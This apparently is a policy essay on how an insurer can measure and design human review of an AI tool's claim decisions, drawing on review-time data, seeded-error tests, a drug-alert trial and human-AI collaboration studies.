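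There is a limit to how fast anyone can read, so a reviewer who decides two seconds after opening a 12-page file hasn't read it, however expert she is. The number of decisions can show the same thing even if no one timed the reviews. One of Cigna's doctors denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours a day over about 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

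A long review time does not prove that the reviewer would catch a mistake. She may have left the case open while doing something else, or read every page and then followed the tool anyway.

The insurer has to work out for itself what a review time between two seconds and ten minutes means. Some compliance guidance flags any review under 60 seconds but gives no evidence that reviews become reliable at that point. No single threshold could suit every task. In the experiments on delayed recommendations, physicians spent more than ten minutes on a written case and radiologists spent about three minutes on an X-ray, while a dental claim with one page of notes might take 20 seconds.

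The insurer could set its own minimum review time for each type of request. It would ask experienced reviewers to read closed requests carefully, check that they decided correctly, and record the fastest times. If nobody can read the file for a back scan and decide correctly in less than 70 seconds, the insurer would have reason to ask about a 25-second review. The reviewer may have a good explanation. For example, she may have already read the file that morning before asking the physician for more information.

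How review time varies with file length is more informative than the average review time. Reviewers who read the files will generally take longer over a 40-page file than over a 3-page one. A reviewer who spends about 90 seconds on each file passes a 60-second minimum every time but can't be reading the longer files in full. A log of the pages the reviewer opened is more direct evidence than either measure of time.

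Planted errors can show whether review times are worth monitoring. If reviewers catch 25% of the planted errors in cases they decide in under a minute and 65% in slower ones, fast reviews are a useful warning sign. If the two rates are equal, review times don't help the insurer spot missed errors. The insurer should compare fast and slow reviews by the same person on the same type of request, because an expert may be both quicker and more accurate than a beginner, and hard cases take everyone longer.

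### When reviewers know about the test

Reviewers may learn to spot seeded cases. They may notice that the same back pain case recurs each month under a new name, or warn each other. To prevent this, the insurer can show each case to a reviewer only once, retire cases after a few months and retest whether reviewers can tell seeded cases from real ones. If these precautions fail, the rechecks of real work will reveal the problem. For example, if the hit rate on planted errors rises from 60% to 85% but the panel still finds as many errors among confirmed cases, reviewers have become better at spotting seeded cases, not at reviewing.

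The insurer can tell reviewers about the programme. Reviewers who know that any case might contain a planted error may check every case more carefully. This would spoil a one-off experiment on their normal behaviour, but it helps in a permanent programme, because the insurer wants to know how well they review under the conditions that will continue. Telling them is also fairer, and they would probably find out anyway.

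Setting targets for reviewers does more damage than telling them about the planted errors. If the insurer rewards only a high hit rate, a reviewer can score 100% by rejecting every recommendation. Adding the false alarm rate prevents this, but she may still spend her effort looking for planted errors instead of reading files. A company can also measure the wrong thing, as Cigna did when it used its detailed data on reviewers to track speed. According to ProPublica, its medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these claims each had handled.

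Using the results to assess the team rather than individuals avoids much of the harm, and small samples make individual scores unreliable anyway. Review times can also help staff by revealing an excessive workload. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. If seeded cases show that reviewers catch most errors only when they spend six minutes on a file, a daily target of 100 files would take ten hours and is too high. An insurer that wants to use individual scores should limit them to coaching, show each reviewer their own data, and delete the detailed logs after a fixed period. Even then, some people will dislike being observed, and good reviewers may leave because of it. The insurer should count this among the programme's drawbacks, along with the panel's time and the 96 minutes a week that its ten reviewers would spend on 20 imaginary patients.

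Organisations have reason to avoid such tests because the results can be used against them. EFF reports that a product manager at Axon said the company does not store original drafts because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". An insurer that knows its reviewers miss 40% of wrong recommendations may later have to explain to a court why it kept relying on their reviews, so some insurers would rather not measure the rate. A regulator could remove this incentive by requiring the measurement, since every insurer would then have similar figures to explain.

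Before the first seeded case enters the queue, the insurer should decide what result would be unacceptable and what it would do about it. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests setting thresholds at which the machine must defer. One minimum follows from the earlier arithmetic. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the errors it catches outnumber the right recommendations it overturns:

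*e* · *h* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

With an error rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2%, the hit rate has to exceed 38%. A team that catches 40 of 50 planted errors passes easily, because the lower end of its confidence interval is 67%. A team that catches 25 of 50 narrowly fails, because its interval starts at about 37%. The 38% threshold is low, and an insurer that considers a wrong refusal much worse than an unnecessary scan should demand a far higher hit rate. If the team fails, the ICO's guidance suggests having a fallback ready, such as returning to manual decisions while developers fix the system. The insurer should also have a panel re-examine recent refusals, because they affect real patients.

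## When does mandatory review make outcomes worse?

An insurer whose reviewers exceed the 38% threshold makes fewer wrong decisions with review than without it. Its patients can still be worse off, because every case now waits for a reviewer. A team that passes the test this year may fail it next year without getting any worse, if the tool improves and leaves fewer errors to catch.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

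The best evidence on delay comes from a trial of software that checked doctors' orders. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. Strom and Schinnar's team began the trial in August 2006, randomly assigning nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals either to the phone calls or to an alert that blocked the order (*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011).

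Penn Medicine calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They had to either phone the pharmacist or enter in the alert window that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The window displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need".

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57% of the 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered one. But one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient missed preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The ethics board had at first questioned the trial because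 it thought denying the control group such an obviously useful alert was wrong. After about six months, the board stopped the trial because of these four patients. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

The trial also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed, so its measure of success did not reveal the problem. The alerts concerned 52 patients, so if the four were among them, about one in 13 went without necessary treatment for a time. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed this harm, since nobody had checked how much bleeding the alert prevented. The trial is therefore weak evidence against hard stops in general. HCPLive quotes Strom's advice to use them "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative.

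The researchers noticed the delays because they checked for them every month. The insurer should do the same. It should record the time from request to letter, separately for urgent and routine cases, and have a clinician check whether the longest waits changed anyone's treatment. It should also provide an emergency route and decide in advance how long a wait must be before it relaxes the review requirement.

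### Fatigue and workload

Clinicians see so many pop-up warnings that they tend to ignore most of them, which researchers call alert fatigue. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, an article on another drug warning, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attribute the modest results of earlier systems to this low response.

Even with the blocking alert, clinicians responded as intended most often in the first three months, and less and less after that. The 55 clinicians who triggered it saw it only three or four times each on average, so they probably didn't tire of this alert alone. They may have been tired of alerts in general, or have learned how to get past this one. They used the pneumonia exception only seven times, so there is little sign that they abused it. An insurance reviewer handles 100 cases a day and has far more opportunity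 to find a shortcut.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants tried less hard when they saw confident AI predictions. An insurer planning its staffing shouldn't assume that the tool will save reviewers time without making them careless. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians took 519 seconds per written case with a language model and 565 seconds without one, a difference that was not significant. But when screening patients for cancer trials, teams of people and AI matched the accuracy of manual chart review and took substantially less time, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

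The time per case determines how many reviewers the insurer needs for its 1,000 daily cases.

| Minutes per case | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed if each reviews for eight hours | Reviewers needed if each reviews for six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 83 | 11 | 14 |
| 15 | 250 | 32 | 42 |

The six-hour column is more realistic, since people take breaks, go to meetings and answer physicians' questions. But even if the insurer's ten reviewers each work a full eight hours, they can finish only 960 of the 1,000 daily requests at five minutes per case. After 25 working days, the backlog equals a full day's requests. At 15 minutes per case, they finish 320 a day, so 3,400 patients are waiting after one week. Clearing that queue would take more than two further weeks even with no new requests. Unless the manager hires 22 more people to keep up at that pace, either patients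 will wait or reviewers will hurry, and a report on waiting times won't show whether reviewers are hurrying.

Longer reviews may be worth the money. Suppose that lengthening reviews from 4.8 to 15 minutes raised the hit rate from 60% to 90% and left the false alarm rate at 2%. Reviewers would catch 15 more errors a day but work 170 more hours, or about 11 hours per additional error. That is a lot of work to correct a dental claim, but it is worth doing when the error could leave a patient without the use of her leg.

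### When people make a better system worse

Besides causing delay, which can harm any patient, review harms patients when a reviewer overrides a correct AI decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as at the insurer.

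The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people did better alone, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73% alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which fits their results, though they didn't test it.

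The average is a poor guide to any particular review because the experiments differ greatly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), most of the systems were classifiers older than today's leading language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, calls the field's findings mixed.

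Later medical research is consistent with the original average. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. It also reports an essay in the medical journal JAMA in which Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that physicians who correct a superior AI are likely to make its results worse. Emanuel and his coauthors admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion, because one runs a health AI company and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

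*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 reports that compared people working with AI to people working alone, and 86% of them had positive findings. Vaccaro and colleagues also found a gain in that comparison. A vendor can truthfully tell the insurer that the tool improves its reviewers' work, even if the reviewers make the tool's results worse. The insurer therefore has to test the tool alone, the reviewers alone and the two together.

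The insurer's figures show how an upgrade could turn a useful review into a harmful one. With a hit rate *h* of 60% and a false alarm rate *f* of 2%, review neither adds nor removes wrong decisions when the tool's error rate is:

*e* = *f* ÷ (*h* + *f*) = 0.02 ÷ 0.62 = 3.2%

Review helps at the tool's present error rate of 5%. If a new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers will catch six of its ten daily errors but overturn about 20 correct recommendations. The insurer will then make about 24 wrong decisions a day, compared with ten without review.

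### Rejected diagnoses and accepted marks

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to see this happening. Three professors and ten trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then diagnosed the same images three months later with an AI's answers on the screen. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95 images. The doctors were right in 64% of their readings without the AI and 90% with it, which was still below the AI's own score.

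In 499 of the 1,300 readings, a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors were right 95.9% of the time when they then adopted the AI's answer (379 of 395) and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it (33 of 104).

The doctors were evidently picking out the more doubtful answers rather than rejecting them blindly. The published totals imply that the AI was right in between 64 and 69 of the 104 rejected answers, or less than two-thirds, compared with 95% overall. In cases of disagreement, the doctors rejected about 70% of the AI's wrong answers and about 15% of its right ones. But the AI was right about eight times as often as it was wrong in these cases, so the doctors lost more right answers by rejecting the AI's answers than they gained.

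Some of this may have nothing to do with the AI. Every doctor did the unaided reading first, so memory or three months' practice could explain part of the improvement. The doctors also got 46 answers wrong that they had originally got right. In 33 of those, the AI's answer matched their original one, which suggests that people answer differently on different days. They spent a median of only three seconds on each image. The researchers had also removed every image on which two specialists disagreed, which probably made both the AI and the doctors look more accurate.

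Junior trainees were right in only eight of their 48 rejections, while senior trainees and professors together were right in 25 of 56. The insurer could let new reviewers send a disagreement to a senior colleague instead of overriding the tool themselves, provided the colleague has time to answer.

Reviewers also do harm when they leave an error uncorrected, and they may do so more readily when they believe a machine made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers randomly attributed the mark of 5 to a colleague or to an AI.

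When the mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval, 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

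In the chest X-ray experiment with physicians, the label had no significant effect on reliance, so the teachers' result may not carry over to medicine. The result also doesn't show that teachers change an AI's correct answers to wrong ones, because none of them saw a correct answer. It matters to the insurer because a wrong refusal is also a harsh error. If the insurer's reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be worst at catching wrong refusals, the errors patients most need them to catch. A patient may also be less inclined to appeal once she hears that a person has checked her case.

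### What average accuracy leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that organisations should send the humans home. In radiology or bail decisions, they write, a rare error can be so costly that it makes sense to keep a person who prevents some of these errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. If a missed error does *M* units of harm and a mistaken override does *O*, review reduces harm when:

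*e* · *h* · *M* > (1 − *e*) · *f* · *O*

With the upgraded tool, which is wrong in 1% of cases, the insurer should keep its review if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a mistaken override. That seems plausible when the tool wrongly refuses an urgent scan. But a reviewer can also wrongly change an approval to a refusal, so the insurer has to estimate the harm separately for the tool's refusals and its approvals.

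Reviewers may also know something that the tool doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, though both may rest on the same shadow in the image. Several of the Greek teachers made a similar point. One asked whether an AI could know that a student had been ill, or that the class had missed lessons because the teacher was away.

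Other reasons for review don't depend on accuracy. A patient may reasonably want a person to consider her case and answer for the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. An experiment can't refute this, but it can measure how many wrong decisions and days of waiting the review adds. The insurer could serve the same purpose with far fewer reviews by offering a quick appeal to a person. But an appeal comes after the refusal and helps only patients who know about it and are well enough to use it.

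### Choosing which cases to review

Some researchers would stop requiring people to review every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, it is best to assign each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which their co-author Pranav Rajpurkar made a more detailed proposal. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they were unsure.

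The table compares several ways of choosing the insurer's cases for review. All of them use the original tool, a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The number of errors in each group is an assumption, and the third row requires confidence figures that separate right answers from wrong ones unusually well.

| Cases reviewed each day | Errors among them | Wrong decisions a day | Errors that no reviewer sees |
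|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 39 | None |
| The 200 riskiest | 35 | 32 | Those in cases that look routine |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 41 | 27 | Confident ones, like the refusal for the patient with the weak leg |
| The 200 proposed refusals | 20 | 42 | Wrong approvals |
| 200 at random | 10 | 48 | Four-fifths of all errors, of every kind |

Reviewing only the tool's refusals can protect patients from wrongful refusal better than reviewing every case. Without any review, the tool wrongly refuses 20 patients a day. When reviewers check every case, they miss eight of these refusals and turn about 15 correct approvals into refusals, so 23 patients are wrongly refused. When they check only the refusals, the number falls to eight. However, the insurer then pays for about 34 unjustified treatments a day, compared with 16 under full review, and some patients are exposed to treatment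 they don't need. The insurer could review every case and still get much of the same protection by requiring a second opinion before a reviewer overturns an approval.

Reviewing fewer cases also leaves more time for each. At 15 minutes a case, the 200 refusals take 50 of the 80 hours the ten reviewers have. They could spend the other 30 hours on a random sample of 120 approvals, which would protect few individuals but would probably expose a new fault. Suppose an update causes three extra wrong approvals a day, the sample covers 15% of approvals, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong approvals they see. There is then a 94% chance that they catch at least one of the extra wrong approvals within ten working days, though about 27 of the 30 will have gone through by then.

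The insurer could also divide each case between the tool and the reviewer, instead of dividing the queue. The tool might check the request against the policy while the reviewer reads the notes for new symptoms. Vaccaro and colleagues think this approach is promising, but only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain in those three was not statistically significant.

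In some places, the law determines which decisions must be reviewed. Arizona requires a medical director to review every refusal on medical grounds, which fits a policy of checking refusals first. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches doesn't permit sampling unless legislators grant an exemption. Under the British draft guidance, the insurer would need a special legal ground for the approvals it doesn't sample.

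An insurer that must review all 1,000 cases can still review urgent ones first and spend more time on some than on others. If refusals get 15 minutes each, the ten reviewers have 2.25 minutes for each approval. The insurer would then have to show that a reviewer can give an approval real consideration in that time.
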